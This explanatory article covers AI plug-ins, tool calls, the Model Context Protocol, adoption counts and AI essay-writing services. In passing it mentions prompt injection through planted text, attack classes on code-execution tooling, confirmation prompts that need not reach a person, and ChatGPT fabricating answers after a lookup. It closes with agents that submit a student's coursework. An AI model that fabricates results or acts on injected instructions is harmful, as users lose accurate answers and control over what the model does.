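# Plug-ins and services built on foundation models, and the risks of autonomous use in science and planning

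## What a plug-in is and how a model's text becomes an action

A plug-in is an add-on that gives an AI model new abilities, such as searching a company's files, changing a calendar or ordering an experiment from a laboratory. The models are foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Most are language models, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI announced plug-ins for ChatGPT in March 2023, and people now use connected models to write essays, design and run experiments, and plan multi-step work. These connections add risks, because an error that would once have only produced a wrong sentence can now cancel a booking or send a payment to the wrong person.

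A language model by itself only produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Another program has to find a request in the model's output and carry it out, so any action that people attribute to a connected model has passed through ordinary software that could have refused it.

### The parts and their names

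Suppose a user asks an assistant to move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday afternoon. The assistant needs two tools, a function that lists the events in a calendar and a function that changes an event. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and supplies its arguments, such as a date or a new starting time.

The host is the program that runs the model, shows it the available tools, and carries out or refuses its calls. People often don't distinguish the host from the model. ChatGPT is a host, while GPT-6 Astra is a model. When someone says "ChatGPT moved my meeting", the model wrote a request, the host passed it on, and the calendar company's computers changed the record. The distinction matters because the same model may have access to a user's email in one host and to nothing in another.

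A connector links a host to an outside service or account and usually provides several tools. A calendar connector, for example, might offer tools for listing, creating, moving and deleting events. OpenAI now calls a connector an "app", and its *Connected apps in ChatGPT* distinguishes apps from plugins. An app connects ChatGPT to a service such as Google Drive or Slack, while a plugin packages capabilities for a task and can contain one or more apps, skills, or both. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin can also include templates that help administrators set up apps, and extensions that let users open files or fill in forms.

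A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells a model how to do a kind of task. OpenAI gives the example of a format for weekly updates. The model reads a skill, whereas a host or an outside service runs a tool. OpenAI tells developers that when a user installs a plugin in Codex, its coding product, the plugin's skills work immediately, but its apps may require the user to sign in first.

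The word "plugin" has changed meaning since 2023, when a ChatGPT plugin was a link to a single service, roughly what OpenAI now calls an app. The general term "plug-in" covers any add-on that gives a model new abilities through connectors, skills or both.

A wrapper service is a separate website or program that sends its users' requests to someone else's foundation model, often with added instructions, and shows them the reply. Its operator runs the host, and so decides what the model reads and which tools it gets, whereas a plug-in extends a host the user already has. For example, a website that forwards essay assignments to a model is a wrapper service, while an essay-writing skill inside ChatGPT is a plug-in, even if both produce the same essay.

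### One tool call from start to finish

The cycle starts when the host collects definitions of the available tools and places them in the model's context, the limited stretch of text that the model can take into account at one time. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that OpenAI inserts the definitions into the system message, a block of standing instructions, in a syntax it has trained the model on. Each definition has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, a formal list of the arguments and their types. In the calendar example, `list_events` takes a first and a last date, and `update_event` takes the identifier of an event and its new times.

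The model receives a tool's definition and later its result, but not the code behind it. OpenAI therefore suggests that developers apply an "intern test" by asking whether a human could use the function correctly given only the text that the model gets.

To move the meeting, the model first needs to find it. It writes a call to `list_events` with Thursday's date. The host reads the call, checks whether the user's settings permit it or require a question first, and sends it to the calendar service. The service searches its records and returns text, perhaps a line with the title "Budget review", the hours 10:00 to 11:00, four guests and the identifier `evt_4821`. The host adds that line to the model's context, and the model writes a second call:

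```json
{
  "name": "update_event",
  "arguments": {
    "event_id": "evt_4821",
    "start": "2026-12-11T14:00",
    "end": "2026-12-11T15:00"
  }
}
```

A call that reads a calendar and a call that changes it have the same form, a name followed by some arguments, and the model produces both in the same way. They differ in what the calendar service does on receiving them. A host cannot always tell them apart by their labels. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard for finding and calling tools that Anthropic released in November 2024, a server may attach notes on how a tool behaves. But Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires hosts to treat these notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Even a call that only reads has some effect, because its arguments leave the host and reach an outside company. For that reason, the same specification recommends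 showing the user a call's inputs before sending them.

The calendar service then changes the record and returns a text confirmation. From this, the model generates a sentence telling the user that the meeting is now on Friday at two. That sentence can be wrong even when the call succeeded. OpenAI says that, for trades made through its financial plugins, a message from ChatGPT does not establish that the provider completed the transaction. Users should check the provider's own record, such as a trade receipt or the calendar itself.

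Calls can also fail, and MCP sorts failures by whether the model can fix them. If the model names a nonexistent tool or sends a malformed request, the server returns a protocol error, which models can seldom fix. If the request is well formed but the service cannot carry it out, the server returns a result with an error flag and an explanation. In the specification's example, the request contains a travel date in the past, and the explanation includes the current date. Hosts should pass such explanations to the model so that it can correct the argument and try again.

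Where the code runs also varies, though the model's part stays the same. Usually the developer of the host writes the tool and runs it. For a few common operations, such as editing files or controlling a browser, Anthropic publishes a standard definition that it has trained Claude to use, but the developer still runs the code. Anthropic runs web search and some other tools on its own servers, so the developer sees the calls and their results together, usually after the tools have run.

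### Signing in, and the step from reading to writing

A calendar service should not let strangers move meetings, so the host needs proof that the user has agreed. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth 2.1, a version of the standard behind many "sign in with" windows. The host's first request carries no proof, and the server rejects it with a message listing the permissions required. The host then opens a browser page where the user signs in and consents. The authorization server, which issues credentials for the calendar service, sends back a code, which the host exchanges for an access token. The host attaches this token to every later request, so the model does not have to handle it.

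A token covers particular scopes, which are named permissions. In the specification's example, a program with the scope `files:read` tries to change a file, and the server rejects the request and responds that the operation needs `files:write`. The program can then ask the authorization server for a new token that covers both scopes. Similarly, a program with only a reading scope for the calendar can call `list_events`, but `update_event` fails until the user grants more permission.

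Scopes and tools together determine the action space, the set of things the model can do. Approval prompts are a separate control. OpenAI says that changing an app's permission setting in ChatGPT only changes when ChatGPT asks before using access the app already has. To remove that access, the user has to disconnect the app.

MCP makes authorization optional, and programs that run on the user's own computer generally take their credentials from their local environment. Some connectors also work outside the standard flow, such as ChatGPT's plugin for iCloud Calendar, which uses an app-specific password from Apple. Where MCP's authorization does apply, a server must reject tokens that were not meant for it, so a token for the calendar does not work at the file store.

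### From the 2023 manifest to the 2026 protocol

Willison (2023), in *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data*, described a complete plugin one day after OpenAI's announcement. It let ChatGPT query a public database run with Datasette, Willison's open-source software. The whole connection consisted of two files on the database's website. The first, the manifest, held one name and description for people and another for the model, a line indicating that no sign-in was necessary, and the address of the second file. The second described the database's web interface in OpenAPI, a standard format for such descriptions. It listed a single operation, which accepted a query in the database language SQL and returned rows of data.

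Willison asked which Datasette plugins were the most popular. The model wrote an SQL query that sorted a table by GitHub stars and took the top five. ChatGPT sent the query, received five rows, and turned them into a readable list with `datasette-dashboards` first at 84 stars. The plug-in's description for the model was in effect a prompt, and much of it warned against a family of commands that the model kept using but Datasette does not accept. A more serious fault was that in a couple of instances ChatGPT made up answers even though it had just looked up the data. Willison suspected that ChatGPT was cutting long results short without notice and that the model was making up the rest.

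An MCP connection has the same two ingredients, a plain description and a formal schema, but arranges them differently.

| | ChatGPT plugin, March 2023 | MCP, revision of 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the host finds tools | Reads a manifest and an OpenAPI file at web addresses | Sends `tools/list` and receives the current tools |
| Form of a call | A web request in the service's own format | A `tools/call` message with one layout for all services |
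| Sign-in | A field in the manifest, set to "none" in Willison's case | Optional, based on OAuth 2.1 for web connections |
| Changes to the tools | ChatGPT seemed to load the manifest only once | The server can announce changes and state how long a list stays fresh |
| Questions during a call | No provision in Willison's files | An `input_required` reply, then a second attempt |

MCP's main benefit is its uniform layout. A developer can write one calendar server and offer it to every host that supports the protocol, with no calendar-specific code in the host. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates one client, a small go-between, for each server. The host keeps the full conversation, and servers should receive only the information they need and should not be able to inspect one another. How much information a server receives in practice depends on the host. OpenAI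 states that an app in ChatGPT may use relevant context from a user's conversations, and from saved memories if that feature is on. For example, a design app asked for a flyer might also receive the user's occupation, such as dog walking.

Before the July 2026 revision, a host and a server began with a handshake and then referred to a shared session. The revision removed both (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Each request is now stateless, meaning that it carries everything the server needs to interpret it, including the protocol version and the client's abilities. The reason for the change is that large services run many copies of the same server, and under the old scheme a request had to reach a copy with access to the session. Now any copy can answer any request without shared storage, according to Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026).

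Some tasks still need memory from one call to the next. In the specification's example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier, which the model includes whenever it calls the tool that adds an item. The event identifier in the calendar example works similarly. The protocol's developers found this better than a hidden session because the model can read the identifier and pass it between tools. However, the identifier is in plain text and might leak, so servers with sign-in should check the user's authorization on every call rather than accept possession of the identifier as proof.

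The revision also tightened authorization. If a reply names the authorization server it came from, the client must now check that server's identity before redeeming the authorization code. The client also may not reuse credentials from one authorization server at another. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, regards these changes as refinements of ideas that OAuth systems have used for years.

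### When the server has a question

Sometimes a tool cannot finish without something only the user has. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* gives a choice, a confirmation and a credential as examples. Before July 2026, the server sent the client a request and kept a connection open while it waited. Under the new rules, the server ends the first attempt with a reply marked `input_required`.

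In the calendar example, the server might respond to `update_event` by asking whether to notify the meeting's four guests. The host shows the question to the user, then sends the original call again under a new number, with the answer attached. It also returns a string that the server sent with the question, which lets the server resume the call without having stored anything. Because that string has passed through a machine outside the server's control, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to treat it as if an attacker had written it. If the string affects access or the outcome of the call, the server must be able to detect tampering.

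This is useful to database companies. In a statement accompanying the release, Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase gave the examples of asking a question before a tool creates a new project that costs money and before it runs a query that would delete data.

The mechanism is a weaker safeguard than it may look. A server does not have to send a question, is allowed to send only the types that the client has declared it can handle, and may not get a reply. The specification also lets the client gather the answer "from the user or other sources", so a completed form does not prove that a person read the question.

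### Why tool descriptions crowd the context

Every tool description that the host loads takes up part of the model's context, and developers pay for it as input. Context is measured in tokens, each of which is a word or a fragment of one. Anthropic counted the tokens for a plausible set of five workplace servers. GitHub's 35 tools took about 26,000 tokens, Slack's 11 took about 21,000, and the 12 tools from Sentry, Grafana and Splunk took about 8,000 in total. Together, the five servers used about 55,000 tokens before the conversation began. The number of tools is a poor guide to the number of tokens, since a Slack tool in this set used, on average, well over twice as many as a GitHub tool. Anthropic has seen tool definitions take up 134,000 tokens in its own work.

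Tool definitions take up more of the context at large companies. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that loading every definition at PayPal would take 140,200 tokens, or 70.1% of a 200,000-token context, leaving the rest for conversation, instructions and reasoning. Storing the processed definitions for reuse lowers the cost of repeating them, but they still take up the same space.

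Performance also suffers as more tools are loaded. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports tests with tools for managing cloud services. With 120 tools loaded, the model Qwen3-MAX took more than 100 seconds to choose a tool and write its arguments. With 180 tools, it took more than 200 seconds. As the definitions filled more of the context, models picked unsuitable tools or wrote malformed calls more often. The share of cases in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. In such a case, an assistant asked to move a meeting would explain how to move it instead of moving it.

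Nobody knows exactly how many tools are too many. OpenAI advises developers to make fewer than 20 available at the start of a turn, but calls this "just a soft suggestion". Anthropic's *Tool search tool* reports that Claude's accuracy declines beyond 30 to 50 tools. The threshold presumably depends on the model and on how similar the tools are, since two tools named `search` are easier to confuse than a calendar and a calculator.

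Both companies address this problem by having the host hold back most definitions and give the model a tool for searching them, so that a request about a meeting loads only the calendar tools. Anthropic says this usually loads three to five tools and cuts the tokens used for definitions by over 85%. The model can miss a tool whose description does not match its search, which gives developers another reason to write descriptions in the words users use.

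A model can also write a short program that calls several tools in a row. The intermediate results stay in the environment where the program runs, and only the final result enters the model's context. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with ordinary tool calls on ten MCP servers and found that it used far fewer tokens and less time. They also identified 16 classes of attack against it, because text from an outside tool can end up in running code.

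### How repetition makes an agent

Moving the meeting took two calls, and the second needed the identifier returned by the first. If Friday at two is taken, the request takes more calls. The model sees the conflict in the calendar's response, looks up the guests' free hours, finds that all four are free at three, moves the meeting to that time and writes to the guests. It chooses each step toward the user's goal based on the previous result. A model that calls tools in a loop like this is an agent.

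The loop is a few lines of code in the host. In Anthropic's version, each response from Claude includes a reason for stopping. If Claude stopped to call a tool, the host runs the tool, appends the result and sends the whole conversation back. Otherwise, the loop ends. Anthropic caps the number of rounds for tools that it runs itself, and a task that reaches the cap pauses until the developer's program sends it back.

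*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness is the code around the model that builds its prompts, calls the tools and keeps track of the state of the task, which are the host's main jobs. The book defines an agent as a system that acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt how it acts, so running in a loop is not quite enough. An assistant that looks up the weather in one city and then another has gone around the loop twice without adapting, while one that gets an error about a date, corrects the date and tries again has at least begun to adapt. The boundary is a matter of degree, and a product's name doesn't show which side of it the system falls on.

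People also confuse agents with plug-ins. A plug-in supplies instructions or tools, whereas "agent" describes how the model uses what it has. The same calendar plug-in can serve a single lookup or a chain of twenty calls. The user doesn't have to be present when a task starts, because ChatGPT can run one when a new email arrives or when someone posts in a Slack channel, and it pauses if an action needs approval. Text from an outsider can therefore start the loop, which matters for prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material that the model will read.

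### Three hard cases

A search box on a shop's website is ordinary software if no model is involved, however sophisticated its ranking. If there is a model behind the box, whether the search is a tool call depends on who decides to run it. Some programs run a search on every question and paste the results into the model's context, so the model receives outside information without calling a tool. If the model writes the query and could have chosen not to search, the search is a tool and the query is a tool call. OpenAI's settings allow an intermediate case, in which a developer forces the model to call a particular function. This is still a tool call because the model writes the arguments, although the developer decided to make it.

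A spreadsheet macro that sorts a column and emails the result acts in the world automatically, sometimes with serious consequences. But it is neither a plug-in for a model nor an agent, because it contains no model and follows steps that a person fixed beforehand. If a model writes the macro and a person pastes it in and runs it, the model's text has led to an action, but the person did the host's job. If a host lets the model start the macro by name, the macro becomes a tool because a model can now call it, even though its code hasn't changed.

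A skill with no outside connection is a borderline case. OpenAI counts such a package as a plugin, and it meets the definition used here because instructions for writing a weekly report, for example, can let a model do something it previously did badly or not at all. The text alone adds nothing to the action space, but it can change what a model does with tools it already has. Suppose a user installs a skill for "keeping Fridays free" in a host that already has permission to write to the calendar. The next time the user mentions a busy week, the model may start moving meetings, even though the skill itself connects to nothing and requires no sign-in.

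## What has been built: counts of plug-ins, tools and their uses

Since March 2023, OpenAI has given outside developers four successive ways to build on ChatGPT: plugins, custom GPTs, apps and plugin extensions. It closed the original plugins after about a year and is now retiring custom GPTs. Developers have also published well over 100,000 tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Counting these tools is much easier than finding out how much people use them.

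### From the plugin store to plugin extensions

OpenAI released ChatGPT plugins to a small group of users in March 2023 and to all Plus subscribers in May. Yan, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*, counted 1,038 plugins in the store. Just over half belonged to five of the 21 categories, of which the largest was data and research at 12.9%. The store accepted no new plugins after November 2023, when OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, and closed in April 2024.

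A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose with instructions, reference files and sometimes a link to an outside service. Creating one requires no code, whereas a 2023 plugin needed a working web service behind it. Yan and colleagues found that 417 of the 1,038 plugins continued as GPTs in the new store.

OpenAI built its next attempt on MCP. In October 2025, *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) announced apps from seven partners, including Booking.com, Spotify and Zillow. Users could browse Zillow's home listings on a map inside the conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in Axios' *OpenAI's push to make ChatGPT the new OS* (2025) that people might come to see ChatGPT as a type of operating system, from which they reach other software. That December, OpenAI opened an app directory and began accepting submissions from any developer,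 subject to review.

Plugin extensions followed in September 2026. Shipper's *Vibe Check* (2026) describes them as full apps inside ChatGPT, which will also recommend them during conversations. Adobe will be among the companies able to offer software this way, according to CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026).

OpenAI is phasing out custom GPTs. According to its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, affected Enterprise customers lost the ability to create new ones on 26 October 2026. Existing GPTs work until 11 December 2026, or until 11 February 2027 for customers with an approved deferral and those under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. OpenAI wants their creators to rebuild them as plugins.

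### Why the early stores disappointed

In June 2023, Willison (2023) passed on a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought plugins had not yet found product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them. The report came from a blog post that its publisher had since taken down, but it matched the experience of Willison, who used ChatGPT's built-in browsing and coding tools every day and had not kept using any plugin from an outside developer.

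Plugins struggled partly because the models were not good enough. Rickard, in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, observed that GPT-4 often picked the wrong plugin or failed to make several calls in a row. Rickard also doubted the idea itself, because users who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, while users who don't know will struggle to steer a model there by chatting. Altman had reportedly said that companies thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT but really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps, which is roughly what wrapper services provide.

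Better models did not solve the problem right away. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 300 app integrations by the end of March 2026, but that app makers described a sluggish start. Users had trouble finding the apps, and the partner companies had limited what their apps could do, neither of which is a fault of the model.

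Use has since grown quickly. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January. More than half of that increase came in August. At Resend, a service for sending email, monthly calls doubled between July and August and passed one million. Daily MCP users at Railway, which hosts software, grew by more than 500% over the same period.

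I would read the figure of 98 with some care, because the foundation promotes MCP and gives no absolute number for January, when use may have been very low. OpenAI was also making connected tools easier to find at the time, and one request can produce many calls. Still, the independent growth at Resend and Railway makes it unlikely that changes to ChatGPT explain the whole rise.

### A census of 177,436 tools

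*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gives the most detailed account of what these tools do. Stein searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, and added servers from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and from two well-known lists. The search produced 73,338 candidates. After Stein removed duplicates, projects without stars and anything that Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified as not a real server, 19,388 servers remained. Their documentation described 177,436 tools, all dating from between November 2024 and February 2026.

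Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the tools by their direct impact. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. In the calendar example, `list_events` is a perception tool and `update_event` is an action tool. A calculator would be a reasoning tool. Human experts who labelled samples of the tools agreed with the model 81% of the time.

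Of the published tools, 50.6% are for perception, 13.4% for reasoning and 36.0% for action. Action tools' share of use, as measured by downloads, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes most of the increase to general tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer.

The rise from 27% to 65% is less precise than it looks, because the registries count downloads of servers, not individual tools. Stein assumed each download of a server meant one use of every tool on it. If a calendar server has two tools for reading and three for writing, each download adds two uses of perception tools and three of action tools, even if the person who installed it only looks up meetings.

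Downloads are also very uneven. In NPM, a registry for JavaScript software, 13 servers received 79.3% of the downloads. In PyPI, its counterpart for Python, 13 servers received 42.9%. The exact overall share therefore depends heavily on a few popular browser-control servers and on whether each is classified correctly. I still think the direction of the trend is credible, since it also appears among the company servers.

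Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of the server downloads. Business, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of the tools but only 5% of the downloads. Scientific research and technical analysis account for 5% of the tools and 3% of the downloads. These figures may overstate the amount of laboratory science, because one of Stein's two examples in that category is a server for Ghidra, a program used to analyze how other software works.

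Software work dominates partly because Stein looked at NPM and PyPI, the registries from which programmers install servers. Most other people connect a service by clicking a button in ChatGPT or Claude, which usually leaves no trace in either registry. Software work had a smaller share on Smithery, which also records the use of servers that run remotely.

### What widens an action space

Stein separates an agent's action space from its autonomy, or how far it works without asking anyone. Autonomy depends on the host's configuration. An agent that can only read a calendar has a small action space even if it never asks permission, while one that controls a browser has a large action space even if it asks before every click. Stein also sets aside the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue, which depends mainly on the model and its memory.

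According to Stein, five attributes of tools widen the action space: direct impact, generality, the stakes and range of the tasks, geographic spread, and whether AI helped write the tool. Direct impact widens it because a tool that changes things adds more than one that reads them.

A narrow tool, such as one that sends cryptocurrency through Coinbase, works with a particular service, while a general-purpose tool, such as one that clicks a mouse, can work almost anywhere. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the period, and 94% of the downloads of general-purpose servers involved the ability to act. Permissions are harder to set for general-purpose tools because a host can block a payment tool by name, but a browser tool that can open a newspaper can also fill in a payment form.

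To estimate stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations in O*NET, a US government database that includes a survey of how much workers' decisions affect other people and their employers. Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception. The number of public servers that could execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Each tool takes the rating of its matched occupation, so a tool that processes medical images gets the high rating of a medical job even though it can't authorise a prescription.

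The evidence on geography is weaker. It comes from the internet addresses used to download 528 servers from PyPI, whose users are mostly Western. About half of the downloads came from the United States and a fifth from Western Europe, but the paper gives conflicting figures for the United States (50% and 57%) and China (5% and 11%). An address may also belong to a rented machine in a data centre far from the person using it.

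AI authorship rose fastest, with the share of new servers showing signs of AI help in their first month growing from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was by far the most common of the AI tools that Stein could identify. If agents can write tools for other agents, the supply of tools no longer depends on how much time programmers have to write them.

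Stein looked for traces such as a coding agent's name in a project's history or a settings file for such an agent. This method misses code copied from a chat window. It can also count a server because of a single mention, so "AI help" covers anything from a small correction to the whole program. Stein also ran the documentation of 197 projects through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Stein's method had caught only 28% of the projects that Pangram flagged, although a person can write the code and have a model write the documentation.

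### What the counts measure

The numbers of tools, downloads, calls and users can change independently, though people often quote them all as measures of adoption. If a company's software installs a calendar server on 50 temporary machines in one day, that adds 50 downloads, perhaps for one programmer. Someone else who connects a calendar in Claude and has it move 20 meetings generates at least 20 tool calls and no downloads.

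Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives the largest figure in circulation, over 400 million downloads a month of the MCP software development kit (SDK). The SDK is ready-made code that programmers use to build MCP servers and the software that connects to them. Stein puts downloads of servers at about 14 million a month.

Timing explains some of the gap, because Stein's figure is for February 2026 and Anthropic's is from July, after downloads had quadrupled since the start of the year. That implies roughly 100 million SDK downloads a month in January, still about seven times Stein's figure. The remaining difference probably comes from what each figure includes. Both hosts and servers need the SDK, private servers use it without appearing in any public registry, and automated systems may download it again each time they rebuild a program. Stein also found download data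 for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. The two figures are therefore compatible, but neither can be converted into a number of people.

| Count | Latest figure | What one unit is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tools | 177,436 (February 2026) | A function described in a public project, whether or not anyone uses it | Stein |
| Apps in ChatGPT | Over 300 (March 2026) | A service available in ChatGPT, often with several tools | Bloomberg Law |
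| Servers in Claude's directory | Over 950 (July 2026) | A server that Anthropic lists for its users | Anthropic |
| Server downloads | About 14 million a month (February 2026) | One computer fetching one server | Stein |
| SDK downloads | Over 400 million a month (July 2026) | One computer fetching the building code | Anthropic |
| Tool calls from ChatGPT | 98 times the January level (August 2026) | One request from a model to a tool | Agentic AI Foundation |

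None of these gives the number of people who use plug-ins. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion users a week, but that includes people who only chat. Anthropic comes closer, saying that millions of people use the servers in Claude's directory every day.

Stein's census does not include private tools. Companies build servers for their own staff and have little reason to publish them, and Anthropic is testing a feature that connects Claude to servers inside a company's private network. The most consequential tools may well be private, since a bank is unlikely to post its internal payment system on GitHub. Stein therefore treats the census as a lower bound on what agents can do.

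### Who gains and who depends on whom

OpenAI sells model access to wrapper services and also runs ChatGPT, which competes with many of them. A wrapper service typically pays for the model's output and has to charge its customers more than it pays. A company with an app in ChatGPT leaves OpenAI to run the model and gets a chance to reach ChatGPT's users, but OpenAI decides which apps those users see.

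The early terms gave app makers limited ways to earn money. Under OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), they could send users to their own websites or apps to buy physical goods, and OpenAI left other options for later. Apps that did well with users might get a more prominent place or a recommendation from ChatGPT. The limits on earning may help explain why partners limited what their apps could do. If a travel company lets customers do everything inside ChatGPT, it can't show them other offers, and OpenAI becomes the company they deal with.

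Developers also have to redo their work when the platform changes direction. Zeff reported in *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* that OpenAI emailed plugin developers just before Christmas weekend in 2023, asking them to turn their work into GPTs. Developers who did so must now turn those GPTs back into plugins, but of a different kind from the originals.

Small businesses are the least able to adapt. OpenAI has already stopped people with personal accounts from creating new GPTs. In *Are custom GPTs going away*, Vickey warned independent wellness professionals that they might need a Business plan with at least two seats, which would double the price for someone working alone.

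A more serious danger for a service is that the platform starts doing the same job. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced apps for documents, spreadsheets and slides. Shipper says OpenAI intends them to replace Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion, and found that they easily replaced Proof, the document editor Shipper had been using.

OpenAI's apps also have a technical advantage. When ChatGPT's agent edits a Google document through a browser, the changes appear very slowly, but OpenAI's own documents don't have this lag. An outside company can't easily match this unless OpenAI gives it the same access.

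OpenAI has also moved into specialist work. The *ChatGPT Business release notes* list OpenAI's own plugins for sales, data analytics, product design, creative production, investment banking and public equity investing. A wrapper service that mainly sells good instructions for preparing sales calls now competes with its supplier, which can include similar instructions in a subscription the customer already has.

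A company that holds something the model lacks is in a stronger position. Booking.com has agreements with hotels, which OpenAI doesn't get by building a better model. The sales plugin that threatens a wrapper service may even bring more business to the company that stores the customer records, because the plugin has to connect to those records. Resend and Railway are in a similar position, since a model can write an email or a program, but someone still has to deliver the email or host the program.

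MCP reduces the dependence somewhat, because a developer can offer the same server to ChatGPT, Claude and other hosts. But it doesn't help users find that server, and each host still controls its own directory and recommendations.

OpenAI now lets ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers spend their allowance in other companies' apps, starting with about 15 partners. This could remove much of a wrapper service's largest expense, the cost of the model. But customers with a ChatGPT allowance would have a reason to stay with OpenAI's models, which would make it harder for the service to switch to a cheaper supplier.

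## Writing services: from editing help to whole essays

An essay-writing website is one of the simpler wrapper services. Students fill in a form with the assignment, the length and the level of the course, and the website inserts their answers into a prompt that its operator wrote in advance. The prompt might tell the model to state a thesis early, answer one objection and keep to a first-year student's vocabulary. Students could type the same instructions into ChatGPT, but many wouldn't know what to ask for.

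A prompt alone can't search for sources, so the program looks up publications in a database and gives the model their titles and abstracts. Citation formatting needs no model, because ordinary software can arrange the author, year and title of each record in the required style. A plagiarism check compares the finished essay with web pages and publications, and marks runs of matching words. Newly generated text usually passes, so passing isn't evidence that the student wrote the essay. A rewriting function sends the text through the model again to change its wording, tone or length.

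A service can also block something its model could do. *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a website that gives students feedback on argumentative essays through invented characters but will not generate or rewrite any text, even though the underlying model could write the whole essay.

### Where editing ends

A model corrects when it repairs spelling, grammar or wording in the writer's own sentences. It suggests when it proposes a topic, source or counterargument for the writer to work out. It drafts when it composes passages that the writer checks and reworks, and it ghostwrites when the writer submits its passages almost unchanged as their own. These labels fit individual uses better than whole products, since a program sold as a grammar checker may also have a button that writes the next paragraph.

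A student might write an essay in Portuguese and have a model translate it into English. The student chose every claim and their order, but the model wrote all the English sentences. This is close to correction in a history course, but it is ghostwriting in an English course, because composing English sentences is what the course teaches.

When a student asks a model for an outline, the model may pick the thesis and supporting arguments while the student writes all the sentences. Software that examines the wording is then unlikely to detect the model's help, even though the model has done the part that a philosophy teacher most wants to grade. But if the student asks for five possible objections, rejects three and builds an argument around the other two, the model has only made suggestions.

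Repeated editing is harder to classify. Each request to "make this clearer" may produce a small correction, but after ten rounds the paragraph may contain none of the student's phrases and make a slightly different claim. The total change is easier to see when the last version is compared with the first rather than with the one just before it.

How much AI use to allow depends on what an assignment is for. A committee at MIT (2026) concluded that a single rule for the whole university would be too permissive in some courses and too restrictive in others. It offered instructors four sample policies, ranging from unrestricted use to prohibition. MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026) repeats the committee's advice that every class should post a clear policy with reasons.

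### How many students use AI, and for what

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK. Of these, 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half the year before that. Most of this help did not involve AI writing the students' work for them.

| Use in assessed work | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
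|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Suggesting ideas for research | 40% | 46% |
| Structuring thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Generating text, then editing it | 25% | 23% |
| Generating text, then editing it with a digital tool | 17% | 22% |
| Including AI text directly | 12% | 15% |

Direct inclusion is the fastest-growing of these uses, rising from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% now. The share of students who consider it acceptable rose from 6% to 15% in the last year, while approval of milder uses, such as explaining concepts, fell slightly. Stephenson and Armstrong warn against close comparisons between years because the list of options has changed each year.

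The 94% includes students whose teachers required them to use AI, and someone who once asked ChatGPT to explain a term counts as much as someone who uses it for every essay, so it isn't a rate of cheating. The 12% may be too low, since it depends on students admitting to something that many universities punish. About 42% of students thought AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject, but only 25% of those in the arts and humanities did.

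Use is less common among younger students. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, cite a nationally representative 2025 survey by RAND, a research institute, in which 54% of US middle and high school students said they used AI for school. Education Week reported in September 2026 that the two largest US districts had since announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York City's covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. Districts can block websites on their own networks but have much less control over homework.

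### Agents that take the whole course

A student who has a chatbot write an essay still has to copy the assignment into a chat window and upload the result. An agent that controls a browser can do these steps too. The student gives it the password to Canvas, a widely used platform for online courses, and it finds the assignments that are due, completes them and submits them.

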